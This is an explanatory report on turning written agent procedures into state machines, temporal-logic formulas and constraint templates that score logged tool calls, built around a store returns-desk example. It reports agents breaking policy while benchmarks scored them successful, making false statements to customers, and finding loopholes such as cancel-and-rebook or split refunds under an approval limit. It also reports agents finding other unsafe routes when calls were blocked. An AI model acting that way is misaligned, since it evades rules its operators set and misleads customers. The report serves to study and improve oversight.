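# Encoding written operating procedures as formal specifications for scoring agent trajectories

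## A written procedure, a log of tool calls and the check between them

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions as well as writing text. Most of these actions are tool calls, in which the model picks a function supplied by a developer, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund, and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. Companies use such agents in customer service, software engineering and health care, and usually give them a written procedure they must follow.

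An agent's written procedure is its operating policy, also known as a standard operating procedure (SOP) or manual. According to Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs*, teams at Amazon use thousands of SOPs, for jobs from code review to incident response, and mark the constraints on each step with the words MUST, SHOULD or MAY. Other procedures are far longer. The simulated bank in Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, a test for customer-service agents released in March 2026, has a knowledge base of 698 documents, and the agent has to find the policy that governs each request before following it.

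Checking whether an agent followed a written policy means examining its trajectory, the logged sequence of its tool calls, their results and, where the log includes them, its messages. Logicians call this a trace. *Soteria* (2026), which presents a system for keeping agents within formal rules, treats each entry as a triple of tool, arguments and result. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the whole difficulty of the check to the mismatch between policy and trajectory, since people write manuals for other people to interpret, while an agent's behaviour is recorded as a list of tool calls.

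An encoding is a formal version of the policy that a program can evaluate. The checker is the program that takes a trajectory and an encoding and returns a verdict or a score. In a case that Anand and colleagues build from a hardware-procurement manual, an employee asks for a monitor that is in stock, so one line of the encoding rejects any trajectory containing a call to `create_purchase_order`. An encoding may be a flowchart, a set of formulas in a temporal logic such as LTLf, or plain code. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the benchmark SOPBench, writes the rules as code for the checker and as prose for the agent.

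The idea is much older than language models. In program verification, researchers state formally how a system must behave and then test its behaviour against that statement. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic to this work in 1977. Researchers on business processes applied the same method to office routines. In conformance checking, as Gatta, Vallati and colleagues (2020) describe it in *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?*, a program compares an event log with a predefined model of the process. The constraint language DECLARE (2007) came out of the same field, and Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, name it as a direct motive for their own rule language. Medicine has had computer-interpretable guidelines since the 1990s. In *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care*, Anani, Chen and colleagues (2014) wrote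 80 rules for stroke treatment and ran them over 49 mock patient records. The results matched a manual check in every case, though the rules covered only 14 of the 19 reasons for withholding clot-dissolving drugs. Hospitals have made little use of such systems, which Gatta and colleagues attribute mostly to clinicians' limited understanding of the models and limited trust in them. Agent benchmarks are the most recent use of the idea, and the early ones checked something simpler than the procedure.

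### The returns desk

Consider a store that puts an agent on its returns desk. The agent has four tools. `verify_identity` compares a customer's details with the account, `get_order` opens an order and returns what the customer bought and paid, `request_approval` puts a question to a supervisor, and `issue_refund` pays money back. The agent can also send messages to the customer. Its operating policy has five rules:

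- R1. Verify the customer's identity before opening an order.
- R2. Open an order before refunding it, and refund no more than the customer paid.
- R3. Get the customer's explicit consent before issuing a refund.
- R4. Get a supervisor's approval for any refund above $200, unless it is for a recalled item.
- R5. When refusing a refund, explain why and offer a reasonable alternative.

Here are three short logs from the desk. An arrow marks the result of a call.

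| Step | Log A | Log B | Log C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `verify_identity` → match | `get_order(17)` → $80 paid | `verify_identity` → match |
| 2 | `get_order(17)` → $80 paid | Message proposing an $80 refund on order 17; customer agrees | `get_order(17)` → $80 paid |
| 3 | Message proposing an $80 refund on order 17; customer agrees | `issue_refund(17, $80)` → done | Message proposing an $80 refund on order 18; customer agrees |
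| 4 | `issue_refund(17, $80)` → done | `verify_identity` → match | `issue_refund(18, $80)` → done |

Log A complies. R1, R2 and R3 apply, and the agent follows all three. R4 and R5 do not apply because the refund is small and nobody refuses it.

Log B has the same four entries in a different order. The agent opens the order and issues the refund before verifying the customer's identity, which breaks R1. If the customer had been an impostor, the check would have come too late to prevent the refund. `verify_identity` and `get_order` only read records, and sending a message doesn't change any. Only `issue_refund(17, $80)` writes to the store's database, and it occurs once in each log. If A and B start from the same database, they therefore end with the same database, in which order 17 has been refunded by $80. A grader that looks only at the final state has to give both logs the same mark.

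In log C the agent verifies identity, opens order 17 and then refunds order 18, which breaks R2. The error is visible in the final database if the customer wanted a refund for order 17, because the wrong order shows a refund. But if the customer wanted a refund for order 18 and had paid $80 for it, the final database is correct even though the agent never looked up that order's price.

A simple program can check R1 and R2. It reads the log from the top, keeping an "identity verified" flag, which starts as false, and a list of opened orders with the amount paid on each, which starts empty. A `verify_identity` call that returns a match sets the flag to true. At each `get_order` call, the checker adds the order to the list and reports a breach of R1 if the flag is false. At each `issue_refund` call, it reports a breach of R2 if the order is not on the list or the refund exceeds the amount paid.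 Log A passes, log B fails at step 1, and log C fails at step 4. The list must include order numbers because a checker that tracked only tool names would find the same sequence in logs A and C and pass both. *Soteria* has a rule of the same form for an airline, which requires every cancellation to follow a lookup of the same reservation.

Cases like B are common in real logs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which set the pattern for customer-service benchmarks, compared the database at the end of each conversation with an annotated goal state. Sierra still measures success on its simulated bank by whether the agent made the correct updates to the records. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) used a program that checks twenty rules to re-examine 456 published runs from the telecom part of τ²-bench, a 2025 successor. In one run, the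 agent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) looks up a suspended phone line, and the record shows that the contract ended on 31 January 2025. The customer pays an overdue bill, and the agent restores the line, which the policy forbids once a contract has ended. The benchmark scored the run 1.0 because it required only that the agent hand the customer over to a human, which the agent did. The rule about ended contracts applied in 32 runs. The agent broke it in 30, and the benchmark counted 22 of those as successes.

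*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) classes 27–78% of the reported successes on τ-bench, across three models, as corrupt, meaning that the agent finished the task but violated some requirement on the way. These violations include false statements to the customer about policy or data as well as broken rules of procedure. GPT-5, one of the three models under test, made the judgments, though the researchers also examined 131 cases by hand. Huang's count is much narrower but easier to trust, since it comes from explicit rules that anyone can rerun on the same logs.

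The same encoding that scores a finished log can also block calls as the agent makes them. The R1 check, placed in front of the tools, would refuse the opening `get_order` call in log B. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports using one library of encoded procedures for both purposes. The library blocked calls in live runs, and in a replay of finished SOPBench logs from 23 models, it wrongly flagged under 1% of the safe logs for 19 of them. But a check that blocks calls cannot make an action happen, as Huang points out, so it cannot enforce the duty to explain in R5. Refusing a call also changes the rest of the run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites one experiment in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents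 found other unsafe routes. This report covers scoring finished logs, which raises neither problem.

### Four points at which meaning can be lost

The verdicts on logs A, B and C look beyond dispute, but only because the example is small and its author chose the rules, the logs and the checks together. In practice different people supply them, and something can go missing at each of four points:

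1. from what the organisation wants to what it wrote;
2. from the text to the encoding;
3. from the log to atomic propositions;
4. from verdicts to a score.

No checker can detect where a written procedure fails to capture what its writers intended. Suppose a customer is owed $300 on one order and the agent issues two refunds of $150. Each is below the limit in R4, so the agent has followed every rule as written without telling a supervisor. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a similar case. An airline policy in τ²-bench forbade changes to basic economy bookings. The model found that it could cancel the booking and make a new one, or upgrade the passenger to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then change the flight. The benchmark's graders expected a refusal and marked these runs as failures. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out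 every path to a modification, which suggests that the original wording was at least partly at fault. Anthropic advises against using the benchmark's airline section to measure policy adherence.

Whoever encodes a written procedure has to settle questions that the text leaves open. R2 limits a refund to what the customer paid. If the agent refunds $80 on order 17 and then refunds $80 on it again, the simple checker described above passes both calls, because it compares each refund separately with the $80 on its list. Most store managers would say that the rule limits the total. Encoders also make plain mistakes. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. Princeton University dropped all 24 from a cleaned set, some of them because the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by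 expecting the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. An answer key covers only one case, but its author has to translate the policy in the same way. Writing the checker twice is only a partial safeguard. Huang's program had a second, separately written implementation, and the two agreed on all 9,120 pairs of rule and run. That is evidence that the code is correct, but it doesn't show whether the reading of the twenty rules is right, because both implementations followed the same one.

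Before a checker can apply any rule, a piece of code or a model called the labeler must determine which atomic propositions hold at each step. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at one step of a trajectory, such as "identity was verified". A call to `verify_identity` may return no match, so a labeler that looked only for the call would count that failure as a verification. "The customer gave explicit consent" is harder to label because it depends on how one reads a reply such as "I suppose so".

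Sometimes the log lacks the necessary information. Suppose the store logs only tool calls, and two runs make identical calls, but the agent asked for consent in only one of them. The two logs are the same, so any checker returns the same verdict on both, and one of the verdicts is wrong. Huang proves more generally that a checker can be exact about a fact only if that fact is the same in all runs that produce the same log. This limit also applies to facts about the outside world. A log can show that a record listed a contract as ended, but not that the contract had actually ended. Cao and colleagues make a related complaint that ordinary logs record the tools and their parameters, but not whether what the agent told the customer matched the data it had retrieved.

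Once the checker has a verdict on each rule, someone still has to turn the verdicts into a number. Log B breaks one rule. Counted against all five rules it scores 0.8. Counted against the three that came into play it scores 0.67, and if any breach fails the run it scores 0. A common refinement gives each rule a weight, as Elkoussy and Perez do, and computes

score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) ÷ (total weight of all rules).

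With a weight of 3 on R1 and 1 on each of the others, log B's score is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. None of these numbers follows from the policy, which does not specify how much worse one breach is than another.

The choice of which rules to count, and how heavily, can affect a score more than anything else. One of the twenty rules in Huang's telecom policy forbids the agent to put text for the customer and a tool call in the same message, and the agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs. Huang set that rule aside as a matter of formatting, and the remaining nineteen flagged 338 runs, or 74%. With the rule included, the figure would have been at least 99%. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe an airline conversation where the same rule applied and which τ²-bench had scored 1.0. The agent cancelled the right two reservations, but it mixed text with tool calls four times,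 made some needless comments and never confirmed that the cancellations had gone through. Their tool, which uses language models as judges, gave the run 85 out of 100. At the returns desk, the agent broke one of the three applicable rules in each of logs B and C, so every unweighted formula gives them the same score. In one, the agent checked the right customer too late, and in the other it refunded an order it had never opened.

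## Flowcharts and state machines that list the permitted paths

The most direct way to encode a procedure is to draw it as a flowchart. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces JourneyBench, a customer-service benchmark in which each box of the chart is a task, such as a credit check, and each arrow carries a condition on a tool's output, such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'`. *SAGE* (2026) also turns customer-service procedures into directed graphs, which a rule engine uses to work out the correct course of each conversation. Charts like these are imperative encodings, meaning that they list the permitted paths and any trajectory that leaves them counts as a breach.

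The exact form of a flowchart is a finite-state machine. It has five parts:

- a finite set of states;
- a set of symbols, one for each kind of event in the log;
- a set of transitions, each a triple (s, a, t), which means that in state s the machine can read symbol a and move to state t;
- a start state;
- a set of accepting states.

A trajectory complies if the machine can read all its events in order, taking one transition for each, and finish in an accepting state. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen) defines a process model almost the same way but allows several start states. If no state has two transitions for the same symbol, the machine is deterministic and the checker has at most one path to follow.

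Four symbols are enough for rules R1 to R3 of the returns desk: *verify* (an identity check that returns a match), *open* (an order lookup), *agree* (the customer consents) and *refund*. A simple machine has four transitions.

| State | Symbol | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | verify | Verified |
| Verified | open | Opened |
| Opened | agree | Agreed |
| Agreed | refund | Refunded (accepting) |

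Log A reads *verify, open, agree, refund*. The machine moves from Start through Verified, Opened and Agreed to Refunded, so the log passes. Log B begins with *open*. The only transition out of Start is for *verify*, so the machine cannot process the first step and the log fails.

The machine checks only tool names, so, like any such checker, it passes log C and cannot apply the price limit in R2. *HEXIS* (2026) uses an extended machine with typed variables, which can hold order numbers and amounts. The machine here accepts only completed refunds, but a log in which the customer hangs up after the identity check does not breach R1 to R3. An encoder who wants such logs to pass must make the earlier states accepting too.

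### Measuring a near miss

A state machine that stops at the first missing transition gives log B the same verdict as a log that contains only a refund. Conformance checking has two standard ways to measure how far each log deviates from the permitted paths.

The older one is token replay. The checker puts a token on the start state, and each event then consumes a token from the state before it and produces one on the state after it. If the token an event needs is not there, the checker supplies it and counts it as missing. Tokens left over at the end count as remaining. Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, give the usual score:

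fitness = ½ (1 − missing ÷ consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining ÷ produced)

In log B, *open* needs a token on Verified, so the checker adds the missing one. *Agree* and *refund* then replay normally. The late *verify* consumes the original token on Start and leaves a new one on Verified. The original token counts as produced, and the checker consumes the final one on Refunded. The totals are five consumed, five produced, one missing and one remaining, which gives a fitness of 0.8.

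The supplied tokens can hide later errors. Suppose that after the late identity check in log B, the agent again opens the order, gets agreement and refunds the money. The stranded token on Verified lets this second round through without a fault, and the fitness rises to 0.875 even though the agent has paid twice. Berti and van der Aalst call this token flooding and give it as one reason most researchers abandoned the original method. They propose a repaired version, mainly for its speed.

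Alignment, the method that replaced token replay, looks for the permitted path that lies closest to the log. It pairs the two step by step. Where both have the same event, the step is free. An event that only the log contains costs 1, and so does an event that only the path contains. For log B the best pairing is this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log B | – | open | agree | refund | verify |
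| Permitted path | verify | open | agree | refund | – |
| Cost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total cost is 2, the lowest possible. A cost of 0 would mean that log B was a permitted path, which it isn't. A cost of 1 would mean that the log and the path differed in length by one event, but both have four. To get a score between 0 and 1, van der Aalst and colleagues divide the cost by what it would be if no step matched, and subtract the result from 1. Here the cost with no matches would be 4 + 4 = 8, so log B scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

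Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest a far higher penalty for skipping a payment than for skipping a minor check. This is sensible, but the encoder then has to choose penalties that the policy doesn't specify. Computing time is less of a worry. In *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026) show that finding the best alignment takes only polynomial time for models with one token, such as a finite-state machine. They also prove that the problem is NP-complete, and so probably intractable in the worst case, even for some simple models in which activities run in parallel.

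### More than one right order

The machine above is stricter than the policy. R3 requires consent before the refund, but the consent can come before or after the lookup. In a new log D, the customer passes the identity check and agrees to an $80 refund on order 17 before the agent opens the order and pays the refund. In log E, the agent opens the order twice, perhaps to check the price again. The machine rejects both logs, although neither breaks a rule. Log F is the double refund just described.

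| Log | Events | Rule broken | Token replay | Alignment cost | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | verify, open, agree, refund | none | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | open, agree, refund, verify | R1 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.75 |
| D | verify, agree, open, refund | none | 0.80 | 2 | 0.75 |
| E | verify, open, open, agree, refund | none | 0.83 | 1 | 0.89 |
| F | log B, then open, agree, refund | R1, and R2 if its limit covers the total | 0.88 | 3 | 0.73 |

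Both methods give logs B and D identical scores, even though in one the agent paid out before identifying the customer and in the other the customer agreed slightly early. No threshold on either score can separate the two logs, so the problem is the encoding, which permits only one of the several paths the policy allows.

Agent benchmarks often have the same flaw by design, because a single reference trajectory is easy to write. *CostBench* (2025) measures the edit distance between the agent's calls and the reference, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divides it by the length of the longer sequence. This is close to aligning the calls with a state machine that has only one path. Logs B and D both score 2 ÷ 4.

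JourneyBench is stricter and scores a conversation 0 if any call is missing, extra or out of order. This is partly justified because Balaji and colleagues fix the tool results in advance, so that each conversation has one intended route through the chart. But log E would still score 0, and so would an agent whose simulated customer ended the conversation too soon, a fault they found among their low-scoring runs.

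It is hard to say how often this fails good runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) had experts review 496 tasks from four families of tool-calling benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). The paper names "trajectory lock-in" as one cause, but the figure also covers wrong answer keys and erratic language-model judges, so it's at best an upper limit. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It replayed valid alternatives through its own checker before the final evaluation, and the checker rejected four of them. Two had found the information by another route, one had got an equivalent fact from a different tool, and one had pieced the fact together from several results.

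Looser comparisons help with one kind of variation but usually have a drawback. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) includes a measure of whether the agent called the required tools in the right order, which should allow the extra lookup in log E but penalise the early consent in log D. *AuditKIT* (2026) pairs each call in the log with a call in the reference, regardless of position, and computes precision and recall from the pairs, so logs B and D both get full marks. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents and recognises that independent read-only calls can come in any order, combines a trajectory match with a match on the final database. This combination can't distinguish logs B and D if the trajectory match is an edit distance, because both logs have the same distance and the same final database.

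AuditKIT also lets the benchmark's author list several valid routes. This works for the returns desk, where R1 to R3 allow the four events to occur in only three orders. But five independent lookups can occur in 120 orders, which is too many to list in practice.

A graph of prerequisites describes all these orders at once. At the returns desk it has three arrows: *verify* to *open*, *open* to *refund*, and *agree* to *refund*. Any order that respects the arrows is permitted. WorFBench, the benchmark that Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, built to score workflow plans written by language models, compares each plan with such a graph. Its program works in three steps:

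1. It pairs the steps of the plan with the steps of the reference graph by the similarity of their wording.
2. It lists orders that the graph permits, up to a maximum of 20, and finds the longest run of paired steps, not necessarily adjacent, that follows one of them.
3. It divides the length of that run by the number of steps in the plan (precision) and by the number in the graph (recall), and combines the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean.

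WorFBench does not score logged tool calls, but its calculation can be applied to them. Log D follows a permitted order in full and scores 1. In log B the longest run is *open, agree, refund*, three events out of four, so the score is 0.75. The graph therefore distinguishes the two logs, but the extra lookup still lowers log E's F1 to 0.89. The cap of 20 orders can also leave out valid ones once four steps are independent, because four independent steps can be ordered in 24 ways.

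A second WorFBench score compares the arrows as well. The program finds the largest set of paired steps with exactly the same arrows between them in both graphs. If a plan has all four returns-desk steps but lacks the arrow from *agree* to *refund*, the largest such set has three steps and the score drops to 0.75. Qiao and colleagues found that GPT-4, then a leading model, averaged 67 on order and 52 on the full graph, and this stricter test explains much of the gap. The full-graph score suits logs less well, because a log records the order of calls but not which call depended on which, so someone would have to infer the arrows.

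A finite-state machine can also allow for the different orders if it has more states. Splitting Start, Verified and Opened into versions for before and after the customer agrees gives seven states, including Refunded. With loops for repeated lookups, the machine accepts logs D and E and still rejects log B at a cost of 2. Each additional step that can happen at any time before the refund doubles the number of states before the refund, which is one reason to prefer separate constraints. *GRAFT* (2026) reports both how closely a sequence of tools matches the reference and what share of its moves from one tool to the next the dependency graph allows.

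### SOPBench

SOPBench is the most developed benchmark for checking agents against a graph of prerequisites. Its first version, AgentOrca, appeared in March 2025 with 663 tasks in five domains: a bank, a motor-vehicle department, a library, a health-care provider and an online market. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) released the current version, *SOPBench*, that June, with seven domains, 167 tools and more than 900 test cases.

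While the agent reads the rules in prose, a second system, the oracle, applies the coded version with the same tools and database. Each task centres on one service action, such as booking a driving test, and on the constraints that must hold before the agent may perform it. Each constraint has one or more verification tools that can establish whether it holds. Constraints combine in four ways, shown here with examples from the DMV:

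| Type | Condition for the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single | one constraint holds | the vehicle has valid insurance before the agent renews it |
| And | all of them hold | the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test |
| Or | any one of them holds | the customer gives the right password or the right social security number |
| Chain | all of them hold, and the agent checks them in order | the customer has a registered vehicle, then that vehicle has insurance |

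These types can nest. To make test cases, Li and colleagues vary which constraints hold, and a language model writes a customer request and a starting database to fit. In one case the customer may take the driving test, in another the customer is too young, and in a third the customer asked for an invalid time slot. The researchers then run each case through the code to confirm that it has the intended outcome.

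An agent passes a case only if all three checks succeed. The constraint check uses the oracle to determine whether the constraints held at each service action. The database match compares the final database with the one the oracle produces. The third check uses a directed action graph, built from the rules, to determine whether the agent made the required verification calls before each service action.

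The graph is needed to detect lucky guesses. Suppose a 30-year-old who has passed the knowledge test asks for a driving test, and the agent books it without looking anything up. The customer qualifies, so the constraint check passes and the database contains the right booking. Only the graph shows that the agent never checked. An agent that habitually guesses would eventually fail a test case with an unqualified customer, but a company auditing real conversations has no matching case, so without the graph it can't tell a lucky guess from a correct decision. The graph isn't enough on its own, because an agent could make every required lookup, learn that the customer is 15 and book the test anyway.

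In the first version, the most common errors were breaches of the action graph, followed by wrong decisions about whether an action was allowed. Database mismatches came third, partly because some actions don't change the database.

The published pass rates are now out of date. In March 2025, GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks and Llama 3.1 70B passed 31%. The reasoning model o1, which the researchers ran only on the health-care tasks, passed 92% of them. By June they had tested 18 models. Reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best, and several other strong models passed 30–50%. When a simulated user kept pressing for a forbidden action in the health-care tasks, the pass rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 51% to 26%.

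The action graph avoids most of the problems with reference paths. An agent can verify the parts of an "and" in any order and an "or" by any accepted route, and an extra lookup does no harm. But each constraint needs a tool that verifies it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they deal mainly with conditions a program can track, and that other kinds may be harder to code. The returns desk has one of these harder conditions, because R3 requires the customer's consent and no tool there looks that up.

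## Temporal-logic constraints on the order of events

The four-transition machine for the returns desk rejected logs D and E because it fixed an order that the policy leaves partly open. With temporal logic, the encoder writes each rule as a separate formula, and a log passes unless it breaks one of them. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) reduced the correctness of programs to two kinds of property. An invariance holds throughout the run, as when two programs never enter their critical sections at the same time. An eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later, as when an operating system grants every request it receives.

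An operating system has no natural end, so linear temporal logic (LTL) in its usual form describes infinite sequences. An agent's log stops. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study the version for sequences that end, LTLf. An LTLf formula is either an atomic proposition or a combination of smaller formulas. The connectives are "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and a handful of temporal operators:

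| Formula | Reading | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| `○φ` | next φ | there is a step i + 1, and φ is true there |
| `φ U ψ` | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step j, no earlier than i, and φ is true at every step from i up to j − 1 |
| `◇φ` | eventually φ | φ is true at some step from i to the last |
| `□φ` | always φ | φ is true at every step from i to the last |
| `φ W ψ` | φ weak until ψ | `φ U ψ` is true or `□φ` is true |

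Only next and until are basic operators, and the other three are abbreviations. A log satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1.

Some formulas have a different meaning on a finite log. On an infinite sequence, `□◇φ` means that φ keeps recurring. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite sequence it means only that φ is true at the last step. If an encoder wrote `□◇message` to make the agent keep the customer informed, the rule would only check whether the log ends with a message. De Giacomo and Vardi also show that LTLf is strictly less expressive than finite-state machines. For example, it cannot express that a log has an even number of steps, though few operating policies need such a rule.

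### R1 as a formula

R1 forbids the agent to open an order before verifying the customer's identity. With the symbols from the state machine, it becomes

`¬open W verify`

In log A, the formula is true because *verify* is true at step 1, and *open* could not have occurred earlier. Log B breaks R1 because *open* occurs at step 1 and *verify* only at step 4. The until half of the formula fails because `¬open` would have to hold at steps 1 to 3, and the always half fails because *open* occurs.

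The weak form of until matters for logs in which neither *open* nor *verify* occurs. In a new log G, the agent greets the customer, who hangs up. The ordinary until, `¬open U verify`, is false for this log because *verify* never occurs, so the log would be scored as a breach even though the agent opened nothing. The weak until is true because *open* never occurs.

The ordering parts of R2 and R3 become `¬refund W open` and `¬refund W agree`. Together, the three formulas contain the same information as the three arrows of the prerequisite graph. Logs A, D and E satisfy all three formulas, and log B violates only the first. The formulas therefore distinguish B from D, which token replay and alignment could not do with the four-transition machine. Log C still passes because detecting its violation requires quantifiers over order numbers.

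### Rewriting the formula after each event

A checker can evaluate a formula by going back and forth over the finished log, but it can also read the log once from the top. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use a technique called formula progression. After each event, the program rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the log must satisfy. If φ′ stands for φ rewritten in this way, the rules for the temporal operators are:

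- `○φ` becomes `φ`
- `□φ` becomes `φ′ ∧ □φ`
- `◇φ` becomes `φ′ ∨ ◇φ`
- `φ U ψ` becomes `ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ))`, and weak until follows the same pattern

An atomic proposition simply becomes true or false, depending on the event.

When R1 is applied to log A, the first event, *verify*, makes ψ′ true, so the whole formula becomes true. In log B, the first event is *open*, which makes both ψ′ and φ′ false, so the formula becomes false. In log G, the greeting makes ψ′ false and φ′ true, which leaves `¬open W verify` unchanged.

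The rule is satisfied if every possible continuation of the log complies with it, violated if none does, and undecided otherwise. R1 is already satisfied after one step of log A and violated after one step of log B.

A duty to do something works differently. The first half of R5 requires the agent to explain a refusal, which can be written as `□(refuse → ◇explain)`, assuming that a labeler can recognise refusals and explanations. For example, a trajectory in which the agent verifies the customer, opens the order, refuses the refund and then explains why satisfies this formula.

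| After | What the rest of the log must satisfy |
|---|---|
| *verify*, *open* | `□(refuse → ◇explain)` |
| *refuse* | `◇explain ∧ □(refuse → ◇explain)` |
| *explain* | `□(refuse → ◇explain)` |

The refusal adds an obligation, `◇explain`, and the explanation satisfies it. The verdict stays undecided throughout because the agent could always refuse something else. If the log ends after *refuse*, the obligation is unmet and the rule fails. It could not have failed earlier, since the next event might have been the explanation. When a log ends, an unresolved ◇ or U counts as a failure, and an unresolved □ or W counts as a success.

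For this reason, Elkoussy and Perez check "eventually" rules only after the run is over. But their language for agent rules, AgentLTL, also has a predicate for deadlines, `WithinSteps`, which requires one call to follow another within a given number of steps. A checker can report a breach as soon as those steps pass without the required call.

Logs that stop too early are therefore a particular problem for duties. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that every valid invoice must eventually be paid, whether at once or months later. If a company exports its logs at the end of the month, every unpaid invoice looks like a breach. A cut-off log can't produce a false breach of R1, because later events could not undo an early lookup. Alamdari and colleagues define their verdicts over endless continuations, so the verdict on an unpaid invoice stays undecided even at the end of the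 log. Anyone scoring finished logs has to add the finite-trace rule.

Progression keeps a separate formula for each rule instead of compiling all the rules into one large state machine, so the checker can report which rule failed and at which step, and an encoder can add a rule without rebuilding the rest. However, progression sometimes misses a verdict that is already certain. For example, the formula `◇explain ∧ □¬explain` contradicts itself, but progression leaves it unchanged and the verdict undecided as long as no explanation occurs. This doesn't matter for a finished log, because the checker can decide every remaining formula when the log ends.

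Counting breaches is a more serious difficulty. Once a formula becomes false it stays false, so the checker reports only the first breach. Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that restores the original formula after each verdict, whether violated or satisfied. This variant would miscount with R1 as written here. Log A satisfies the formula at step 1, the program restores it, and the proper lookup at step 2 then counts as a breach. The remedy is a labeler that keeps "identity was verified" true from the check onwards.

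### Declare templates and rules that never came into play

Few people who write operating policies can write temporal logic. DECLARE, the constraint language from business-process research, gives them ready-made templates with slots for the events. Each template stands for an LTLf formula, as *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) sets out, and a specification is the conjunction of all the filled-in templates. Three of them cover much of what a procedure says about order:

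| Template | Formula | Activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence(a, b) | `¬b W a` | b | R1, with a = *verify* and b = *open* |
| Response(a, b) | `□(a → ◇b)` | a | R5, with a = *refuse* and b = *explain* |
| Absence(a) | `¬◇a` | start of the log | no purchase order for an item in stock |

Precedence(*agree*, *refund*) allows any number of refunds after a single agreement, so it passes a log in which the customer agrees once and the agent pays twice. Alternate precedence, a stricter variant, rejects that log because it requires a new agreement before each refund, but it still passes log F, where the customer agrees both times. *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) lists a version of absence that takes a number, which can limit the log to one refund. That constraint rejects log F but also forbids a second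 refund on a different order.

*Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) defines the activation of a constraint as an event that imposes obligations on other events in the same log. If no activation occurs, the constraint is vacuously satisfied, meaning it holds only because the situation it governs never arose. For example, log G satisfies R1, R2, R3 and the formula for R5, although the agent only said hello. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) treats vacuous satisfaction as a third outcome, separate from satisfaction and violation.

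If a formula is true for a log, the checker tests for vacuous satisfaction by also evaluating `◇activation`. If that is false, the pass is vacuous. For R1, this formula is `◇open`, which is true for log A and false for log G. Absence constraints are active from the start, so they never pass vacuously. Activation may also depend on data. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) gives the example of a rule that bars only non-managers from deciding applications. Similarly, R4 would become active only at a refund above $200.

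Counting vacuous passes, where a rule is satisfied only because it never applied, can reverse the conclusion drawn from a score. In Huang's telecom data, the agent complied with the rule about ended contracts in 93% of all 456 runs, but in only 6% of the 32 runs where the rule applied. Elkoussy and Perez had the same problem when they required every entity in an answer to appear in a file the agent had read. Most of the larger models' apparent improvement under a stricter prompt came from refusals, which name no entities and so pass automatically.

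The second figure is nearly always the one to report, but it has a weakness too, because an agent that avoids all refunds never activates R3. A low number of activations is therefore worth reporting beside the rate.

### AgentLTL

AgentLTL applies this logic to tool calls. It records each call as a name, a set of arguments, a result and a position. Its built-in predicates test whether a call occurred, what its arguments and results were, how many times it occurred, and whether it came before or after another call. An encoder can combine these predicates with the temporal operators above and with quantifiers over items such as orders or files.

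The predicates don't always behave like the propositions in the R1 formula. `Called(verify_identity)` is true if the call occurs anywhere in the log, so the call at step 4 of log B makes it true from step 1, and the formula `¬Called(get_order) W Called(verify_identity)` would pass log B. `Before(verify_identity, get_order)` compares the first occurrence of each call and correctly fails log B, but it is also false whenever either call is missing, so it fails log G. To encode R1 exactly, an encoder has to allow for logs with no lookup or write a custom predicate that reads the current step.

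For their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez divide the constraints into six layers. The compliance score is the weighted formula from the discussion of log B, with these weights:

| Layer | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | the agent took the right branch and not the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| L2 | arguments that the prompt supplies | 1.5 |
| L3 | the whole sequence of calls, in order | 4.0 |
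| L4 | the order within pairs of calls | 3.0 |
| L5 | the number of calls to each tool | 3.0 |
| L6 | all arguments, including computed values | 1.0 |

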